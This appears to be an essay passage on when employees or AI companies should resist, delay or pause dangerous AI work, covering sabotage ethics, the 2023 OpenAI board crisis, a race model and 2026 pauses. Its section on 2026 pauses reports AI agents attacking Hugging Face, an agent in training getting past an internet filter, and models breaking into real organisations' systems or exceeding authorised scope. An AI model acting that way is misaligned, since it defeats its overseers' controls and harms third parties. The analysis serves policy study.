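Imminence is the most disputed condition. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should drop it, since if force is the only defence, it makes no sense to forbid it just because the attack is some way off. This seems right in principle, and it matters for AI because the last good chance to stop a dangerous model might come during training, months before it hurts anyone. But those months also give directors, regulators and other testers time to act. The further away the harm is, the harder it is for an employee to know that nothing else will prevent it,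 and so to meet the next condition.

An employee could sometimes show that no channel works, since an internal review may take longer than she has. Regulators count as channels too, so a manager's failure to respond isn't enough to show this. Rawls also thought people may stop making appeals once earlier ones have shown that the majority won't change its position. The employee need only consider options she has evidence of, just as someone under attack can't use an escape route they don't know about. But in an example from the literature on self-defence, a man destroys his own Taser and then claims he had no choice except to shoot his attacker. An employee who kept quiet for months and finds the night before the release that nobody can answer in time has a similar problem.

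The requirement of least force depends on each option's chance of success as well as the harm it does. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, killing him probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him probably doesn't. So if a warning to the board has a fair chance of working, the requirement rules out damaging the model, even if damage would be somewhat more likely to work. An insider may also be unable to tell how far the damage will spread. A fault in one system can disable another that a hospital depends on, or destroy records that investigators would need.

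Interference rarely has a good chance of success, because developers can usually restart from a saved copy. Delay is useful if the directors meet in two days, but it achieves little if the managers simply repeat the step. Philosophers sometimes defend hopeless resistance. In one case, a man surrounded by killers shoots one or two of them with his last bullets although he will certainly die, and some writers justify this as a defence of his honour or as a protest. That reasoning doesn't justify secret sabotage, because nobody can recognise it as a protest and much of the harm would fall on innocent customers and colleagues.

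Being willing to answer for the act is the only condition she fully controls. She would have to own up and accept losing her job, and perhaps being prosecuted or sued. Some philosophers think it unreasonable to expect dissenters to accept very long prison sentences. She also has a practical reason to own up at once, because her colleagues can't make the system safe again until they know what she changed.

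Suppose an employee is 80% sure of each of four things: the danger is real and grave, no reporting channel will work, no milder action would be enough, and her plan will succeed. If these judgements are independent, the chance that she is right about all four is only 41%. If colleagues saw the same evidence and did not act, the person who does act is also likely to be the one who most overestimates the danger, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

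Covertly damaging a model is very unlikely to meet all five conditions, and a saboteur who chooses to stay anonymous fails the last one. Openly halting a system could meet them in an emergency, when the system is already doing serious harm and nobody in charge can be reached in time.

### The call to stop doing good work

Around the start of March 2026, someone posted *OpenAI employees* on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the US military on terms that Anthropic had refused. The writer thought OpenAI's staff could stay in their jobs but had to stop doing good work. The writer suggested that they could overlook faults, pretend to review code and blame mistakes on people who had left, and said that if they lost their jobs, they could easily find others.

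Several commenters objected to the dishonesty. One argued that every contract includes an unstated promise not to work secretly against the other side, and that people who break it make it harder for anyone to trust them again. Another replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay, and owe more loyalty to their teammates than to the company. A third said that OpenAI had broken the bargain first by abandoning its founding promises to benefit humanity. The first commenter accepted this as a legitimate point, but thought that anyone calling for sabotage had to make that case in full.

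The argument about pay is a good defence of someone who does only what her contract requires. It doesn't defend a fake code review, because a teammate who may have had no part in breaking OpenAI's promises will rely on it. Safety work depends on trust more than most work does. If managers learned that one evaluator had invented a failure in order to block a release, they would have reason to doubt the next evaluator who reported a real one.

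One commenter also said that choosing between being trustworthy and doing good would be a hard moral question if there were no honourable way out, but that OpenAI's employees can simply resign. This defeats the case for slacking for anyone who mainly wants to stop contributing to harm. It is a weaker reply to someone who believes that only an insider can prevent a catastrophe, since resigning would leave the potential victims in the same danger. Another commenter, who had once considered joining OpenAI intending to do a bad job, thought it would be worse to turn against an employer after joining in good faith, but allowed an exception if one could be much more confident than the post justified that the fate of the world was at stake.

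One commenter also objected that a weakened OpenAI might lose the race to Google DeepMind or xAI, which the commenter trusted less. Someone replied that the leading companies were far ahead of the rest, so slowing any of them would delay the most dangerous systems and put less pressure on the others. An ordinary employee can't know who is right, because that depends on how close the rivals are and how carefully they would behave. The objection also applies equally to resigning if enough good people resign, so it gives no reason to consider sabotage worse than resigning.

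The best objection to the post was that some employees would stop doing good work while others carried on, making the product less safe without slowing its development much. A fault that an engineer ignores to spite her employer may later harm a user. The commenter who worried about rivals thought that deliberately poor research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would be among the worst things anyone could do. In *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026), a discussion of the same military contract, one participant said that because OpenAI may well build a superintelligence, it matters that its safety team is good, whether or not anyone trusts the company.

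Another commenter distinguished work-to-rule from dishonest sabotage and thought work-to-rule was probably justified against an evil employer. The objections about trust don't apply to an engineer who works to rule openly. She should still report faults that could hurt people, which most safety jobs require anyway. The same commenter would also have allowed tactics that halt an office's work without an outright lie. That goes too far, because someone who raises pointless objections to waste time misleads her colleagues about her reasons, and they may learn to ignore serious objections.

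The writer stood by the main point but admitted writing the post quickly and asked whether to replace it with a better version.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best-known attempt to intervene at an AI company came from people who had the authority to act. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the announcement.

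The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

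A law firm that OpenAI hired reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

More evidence came out in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. His document ran to 52 pages, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Former director Helen Toner said in testimony quoted by Fortune (2026) that there was "no one single cause", and pointed to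 Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. Murati said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

This testimony makes it more likely that the directors had serious reasons. Toner had her own decision to defend, but Sutskever had little to gain from criticising Altman, given his stake in OpenAI. Arise News' *Ex-OpenAI Scientist Says He Spent Year Gathering Evidence Against Altman* reported that Sutskever told the court the stake was worth around $7 billion. None of the testimony shows that Altman was about to release a dangerous model.

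The directors had prepared their evidence against Altman far better than they had built support for dismissing him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Employees had no clear explanation either, and many were about to sell shares at a price that the crisis put at risk. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had spent a year on the case for removing Altman, but he seems not to have decided beforehand how much damage he would accept to keep Altman out.

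An employee who interferes without authority is in an even weaker position than the directors were, because the people affected by her decision can reverse it without a vote and needn't accept that she had any right to make it. But the directors wanted to change who ran the company, which required the lasting cooperation of hundreds of people, whereas someone halting a single system may need the halt to last only a few hours. The episode also doesn't show how staff would respond to a measured danger, because the directors never presented one.

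The episode shows how much power employees have when they act together. They had no formal authority over the board's decision, but they got it reversed by signing a letter and threatening to leave, which they were entitled to do. If 700 people could bring back a chief executive that way, a much smaller group of engineers with skills the company needs might be able to delay a release without damaging anything.

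### What the evaluator should leave alone

The evaluator shouldn't tamper with the model or the release. The six breaches she found show that something is wrong, but not that anyone faces grave harm. She can still go to the board's safety committee and perhaps to a regulator. If she tampered, the company could soon repair whatever she broke, and it would have a good reason to doubt the results of her 200 runs.

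An evaluator can work to rule if she does it openly. She tells her manager that she will run the tests her job requires and report every fault she finds, but that she won't work weekends to get a model out on time. If other evaluators agree with her, they can say so together.

An employee should interfere without authorisation in one kind of emergency. Suppose her company's model is on sale, and late one night she sees it deleting patients' records at a hospital. She can suspend the hospital's access but isn't authorised to, and nobody who is authorised answers the phone. She should first call the hospital, whose staff may need the system for something urgent. If they want it stopped, or if she can't reach them and the deletions continue, she should suspend access for that hospital only, tell her managers immediately what she did and why, and let them decide when to restore access.

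Before the release, she can prepare for that night by asking her manager for written authority to pause the model in an emergency and for the phone number of someone who will answer.

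## A developer or deployer holding back on its own

The evaluator's company could end her dispute by voluntarily delaying the model's release. It could then replay the six breaches without having to release the model in ten days. But a rival might release first. AI companies disagree about how much that should matter, and some have changed their positions since 2023.

On one view, it shouldn't matter whether rivals will release unsafe models anyway. A company that sells a model it believes to be unsafe endangers its customers and anyone else the model reaches. A restaurant isn't excused for serving bad oysters because the place next door serves them too. Every company can also use the same excuse. If each releases because the others will, they all release, and each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference.

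The opposing view takes the older chemist's advice to George and applies it to companies. A careful developer that pauses doesn't stop the technology, and it may lose its influence over how others build it. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would decide how fast the technology advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer study the safety of the newest models.

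How much a company protects people by withholding a model depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one willing model, so if a rival already sells one, withholding a second protects few people. A model that breaks its rules unprompted adds to the harm even if rivals have already released similar ones. The breaches the evaluator found are of this second kind. Her company could reasonably consider its rivals when deciding how strictly to filter chemistry questions, but their conduct is a poor reason to ship a model that misuses files.

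That leaves the worry about who is ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to matter most.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

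A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it has made a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

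*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if the right-hand side is more than 1. At this point, a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Skimping pays when *μ* is small, since a little less caution can then beat a lot more skill. It also pays when teams dislike each other, and when there are many of them, because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by gambling.

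Information changes the choices. A team that knows only its own capability sets *s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team looks at the gap between itself and the runner-up and sets its safety at that gap divided by *e*. A close second therefore pushes the leader's precautions towards nothing. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

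| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race to build AI and were surprised to find that it is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous. It makes the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than caution, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one that took risks with safety.

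Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if one team simply commits itself to total safety, but their rules allow the calculation. In the top left cell of the table, two bitter rivals are each at *s* = 0.5. If one commits to *s* = 1 and the other knows it, the other's best reply is to become safer too, at about 0.82, because it is now likely to win anyway and so has more to lose from a disaster. The uncommitted team then wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. With a third team the benefit shrinks, since the two uncommitted teams still race each other. One team's commitment then cuts the risk from 67% to about 50%, roughly the same as if that team had left the race.

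In this model, a team that holds back alone does give up the lead, but it still makes a disaster less likely. This result depends on rivals responding to incentives. If the team's only rival takes no precautions whatever anyone does, a completely safe team is certain to lose and disaster is certain to follow. The team would do best to cut its own safety to one third, though disaster would still follow 93% of the time. People who defend staying in the race usually have such a rival in mind, and they should say which company it is and why they think it won't respond to incentives.

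Real AI companies release models every few months, learn from each other's accidents and answer to governments. They aren't in a single race with one finish, so the numbers in the table are not forecasts.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before Anthropic changed the pledge, still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. However, a footnote let Anthropic lower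 its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without them.

Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company should avoid binding itself in advance. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

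The version in force from 8 July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic promises to do in three situations. Two of these involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

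If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

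None of these promises covers a close race against careless rivals, where Armstrong and colleagues would expect the most danger. For that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it reworded the framework on 2 April to make clear that it remained free, as any company is, to pause whenever it saw fit.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

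OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

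The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but it still allows them to weaken gradually. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with slightly better ones. Two companies with the same clause could also take turns relaxing their safeguards, each to just above the other's level. The requirement to announce any change is more useful because it gives critics and regulators something specific to object to.

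Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the 2025 wording may not last.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI determined on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out that attack a week earlier. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

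On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and within days said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence, but the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would restart training once it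 was confident in additional safeguards.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. This is the closest real case to the evaluator's, since OpenAI measured a failure of the same general type before a planned release and held the model back.

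OpenAI made all these decisions itself. In a statement on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

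They also promised to publish the company's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. In the race model, telling rivals how capable you are usually makes a disaster more likely. But companies can't agree on limits they can't measure, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Whether the promise is worth the risk probably depends on whether it leads to shared thresholds or only lets rivals see how close they are.

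### Anthropic's delays and Amodei's two essays

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest of which took place in April. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

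In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow down (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for people to learn much about their dangers by studying them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

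He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company three days earlier, which added to the pressure on it.

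Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) described the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also set out principles for legislation. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers thieves would need to copy it, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

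Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt.

The pause is partial, since smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same overview reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 others will follow, and that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Using the delay for this work achieves more than just waiting for January.

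Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no one outside Anthropic saw the original November date, which makes the delay hard to verify, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in a filing of 26 October, before it sold shares to the public on 19 November. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the second essay, though index funds had to buy them that day regardless.

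Tech Trenches still accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement to investors in the filing would carry legal risk. An earlier delay seems to have been a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months.

The embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the dates. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in September that their access would be permanent, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. By December thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but had not given them everything an employee sees, because both had trade secrets to protect. This limited access weakens the case for lone restraint more than it might appear to, because in the calculation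 above a rival becomes more careful only if it knows that the other team has committed itself.

### How competitors responded

Rivals copied the easier commitment, to admit evaluators. Altman promised on the day of the first essay that OpenAI would do so on the same terms, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported. A voluntary White House accord in September advocated similar steps. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

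Google kept releasing models after OpenAI's wider pause began. It announced Gemini 4 Argon days later, on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's second essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that Google saw no reason to wait, but not that it sped up to exploit anyone's pause, since it had surely planned them long before.

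Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He is not a neutral source, but OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators supports his claim. This influence works best for practices that require little sacrifice and attract recruits, whereas a delay requires a lot. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

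Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei gives no reason for that last belief, and should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. This is a good question, because the objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause.

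To address the problem of competition, Amodei wants Congress to extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and make it compulsory for every leading company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of research by that date.

The record of 2026 supports short, specific delays more than either extreme. OpenAI stopped its largest training run, restarted it and still had Astra on sale in early September. Neither company lost its place among the leaders by holding a model back for weeks, so a developer that measures a failure it can fix in that time has little excuse for releasing the model before fixing it. An open-ended pause by one company is harder to justify by its effects, because competitors would overtake that company within months. A company that expected its next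 model to kill people would still have to stop, for the same reason the restaurant does. Anthropic says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also sell a model but refuse to allow some uses of it. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military under a contract signed in 2025, but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers permit any lawful use. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* mentions that Amodei was about to meet defence officials the same week Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

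Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, writing that he could not "in good conscience" accept. He objected to autonomous weapons largely because he thought current models were too unreliable, and he offered to help improve them. He also objected to mass surveillance on moral grounds, and better models would have strengthened that objection.

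President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label the government had previously used only for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard but said the contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance. It tightened the wording a few days later after heavy criticism.

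Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled whether the designation was lawful. In September Anthropic joined the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but does not resolve the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

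The race argument is weak in this case because Anthropic gave up a customer but could keep training models and doing safety research at full speed. The Pentagon easily replaced Anthropic, so the refusal didn't directly protect anyone, though the publicity may have led OpenAI to revise its surveillance terms. The government's reaction harmed Anthropic more than losing the customer did. A company weighing a similar refusal has to consider how an angry government customer could use its legal powers against the rest of its business.

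### When a deployer has to stop

The argument about races hardly applies to a hospital that stops using an AI system, because stopping doesn't give a rival a lead in building the next one. Stopping is usually difficult for a hospital because it has come to depend on the system.

European law will soon require some deployers to hold back. Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. A deployer must monitor how the system works, following the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable, it must tell the supplier or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must inform the supplier immediately, and then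 the distributor or importer and the authority.

The threshold is fairly low, because a deployer only needs "reason to consider" that there may be a risk and doesn't have to prove one or find its cause. The evaluator's result would probably be enough for a hospital, if the hospital saw it. A deployer that ignores the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

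The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital has to rely on its contracts, medical device law and its ordinary duty of care.

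The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, without any such law. Researchers had designed Tessa to give pre-written answers about body image. In May 2023 it advised Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, to lose one to two pounds a week, weigh herself regularly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This advice is dangerous for many of the people Tessa was meant to help. Maxwell posted her account on 29 May. A NEDA official at first called it untrue, but Maxwell had screenshots, and the charity took Tessa down the next day.

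Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI to it. NEDA said it hadn't known about the change, while Cass said the contract allowed it. NEDA hadn't been watching the conversations closely enough to notice the fault, so it learned of it from a user. The kind of monitoring Article 26(5) requires might have caught the fault sooner.

NEDA had also planned to close its staffed telephone helpline on 1 June, so when it withdrew Tessa, it had almost nothing to replace it with. A hospital that builds its records around an AI model can avoid this by keeping a manual procedure that staff still practise, and by requiring the supplier by contract to announce model changes in advance.

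## Whether a refusal changes what gets built

A company may release a doubtful model on the grounds that its rivals would release one anyway. Its engineers make the same argument about each other when they say that if one of them refuses the work, a colleague or a new recruit will do it and the same model will come out. According to this replaceability argument, a person's contribution is the difference between what happens if she does the job and what happens if her replacement does it. If there is no difference, refusing achieves nothing and she may as well keep the job. The philosopher William MacAskill used a version of the argument in 2014 to defend people who take well-paid jobs in ethically doubtful industries so that they can give much of the money away.

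Bernard Williams would say that outcomes are not all that matters, but most people who refuse to build an AI system also hope to make someone safer. Whether they succeed depends on hiring, colleagues and publicity.

### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover gave the argument its best-known philosophical treatment in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are having lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch, so each has plainly harmed someone. The bandits then begin to worry about harming people, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go as hungry as before.

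Glover thought it absurd to excuse the bandits because of their new method. Under his principle of divisibility, if it takes 100 such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person who performs one has caused a hundredth of it. He applied the principle only to harms that build up gradually, not to results that depend on a threshold. In an election won by thousands of votes, one more vote doesn't change the result.

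Building a large model is like the bandits' theft of the beans, since hundreds of people each improve the model slightly. An engineer can't excuse her share by saying that nobody would notice it. But a bandit who leaves his bean in the bowl saves nobody from hunger if another bandit eats it. The principle of divisibility implies that the engineer's work does some harm. To know how much of that harm she would prevent by refusing, she still has to find out how much of the work someone else would do in her absence.

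### An invented vacancy

Suppose she resigns from a project that has two years to run. Her post stands empty for 3 months, and then a replacement works at 90% of her level for 21 months. The company loses 3 months plus a tenth of 21 months, which makes 5.1 months' work out of 24, or 21%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What happens to the post | Time empty | Replacement's output | Work lost out of 24 months |
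|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vacancy | 3 months | 90% | 5.1 months (21%) |
| Scarce skill | 9 months | 60% | 15 months (63%) |
| More zealous replacement | 3 months | 120% | None: a gain of 1.2 months (5%) |
| Company closes the post | 24 months | None | 24 months (100%) |

The older chemist had the zealous replacement in mind when he urged George to take the weapons job.

The 21% loss applies to only one person's work. If 100 people contribute equally to the project, losing 5.1 months of one person's time delays the model by about a day and a half. If the engineer moves to a rival that builds similar models, the industry as a whole loses almost nothing.

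The table also leaves out her effect on colleagues, which can be larger than her own output. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay et al., 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. If a leading AI researcher has 20 close collaborators and each becomes 5% less productive, the company loses another 24 months of work over two years. Few engineers are that important to their colleagues, and someone who resigns can still answer a former colleague's questions if her contract allows it.

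Her colleagues may also resign in response. If each resignation prompts 0.3 more on average, the total is about 1.4, including hers, and the loss rises from 5.1 to 7.3 months. If each prompts one or more on average, resignations continue until few people are left who would consider leaving.

Public attention could matter much more than either. A three-month delay to the whole project would remove 300 months of work. If the engineer's public statement has a one in sixty chance of causing such a delay, its expected effect is about as large as that of leaving her position vacant. But this estimate is easy to abuse because it depends heavily on a small probability, and nobody knows whether the real chance is one in sixty or one in six thousand.

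### When a safety worker leaves

The same calculation is a reason against refusing when the work makes a model safer. If a safety researcher resigns, the company may lose 21% of the protection her work would have provided over two years, or all of it if the company closes her post. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in the same month its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, then joined Anthropic and continued his research there.

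People who stay can overrate their contribution as well. If a capable replacement is waiting, a safety researcher adds only the difference between her work and the replacement's. She has a better reason to stay if she knows something that a newcomer would need months to learn, or if an important decision is close. The evaluator's manager could find someone else to sign in an afternoon, but nobody could fill her post within ten days, so if she left now, the company would lose all the testing she would have done before the release.

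### Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the usual example of staff changing what their company builds. The US Defense Department set up the project in 2017 to use machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google began supplying software for it that year. Most of Google's staff learned of the contract in early 2018. By April, more than 3,000 of them had signed a petition, and the total later passed 4,000. The petition asked the chief executive to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war.

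About a dozen people resigned over the contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin whom Google had asked to work on the project, left that year and later campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons. Nine other engineers stayed but refused to build an "air gap", which would isolate secret work from other networks. Google needed the air gap to bid for more sensitive military contracts, but postponed it after they refused.

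At a staff meeting on 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She reportedly added that the backlash had been terrible for the company. An executive has little reason to invent that, so the protest very probably caused the withdrawal. Six days after the meeting, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

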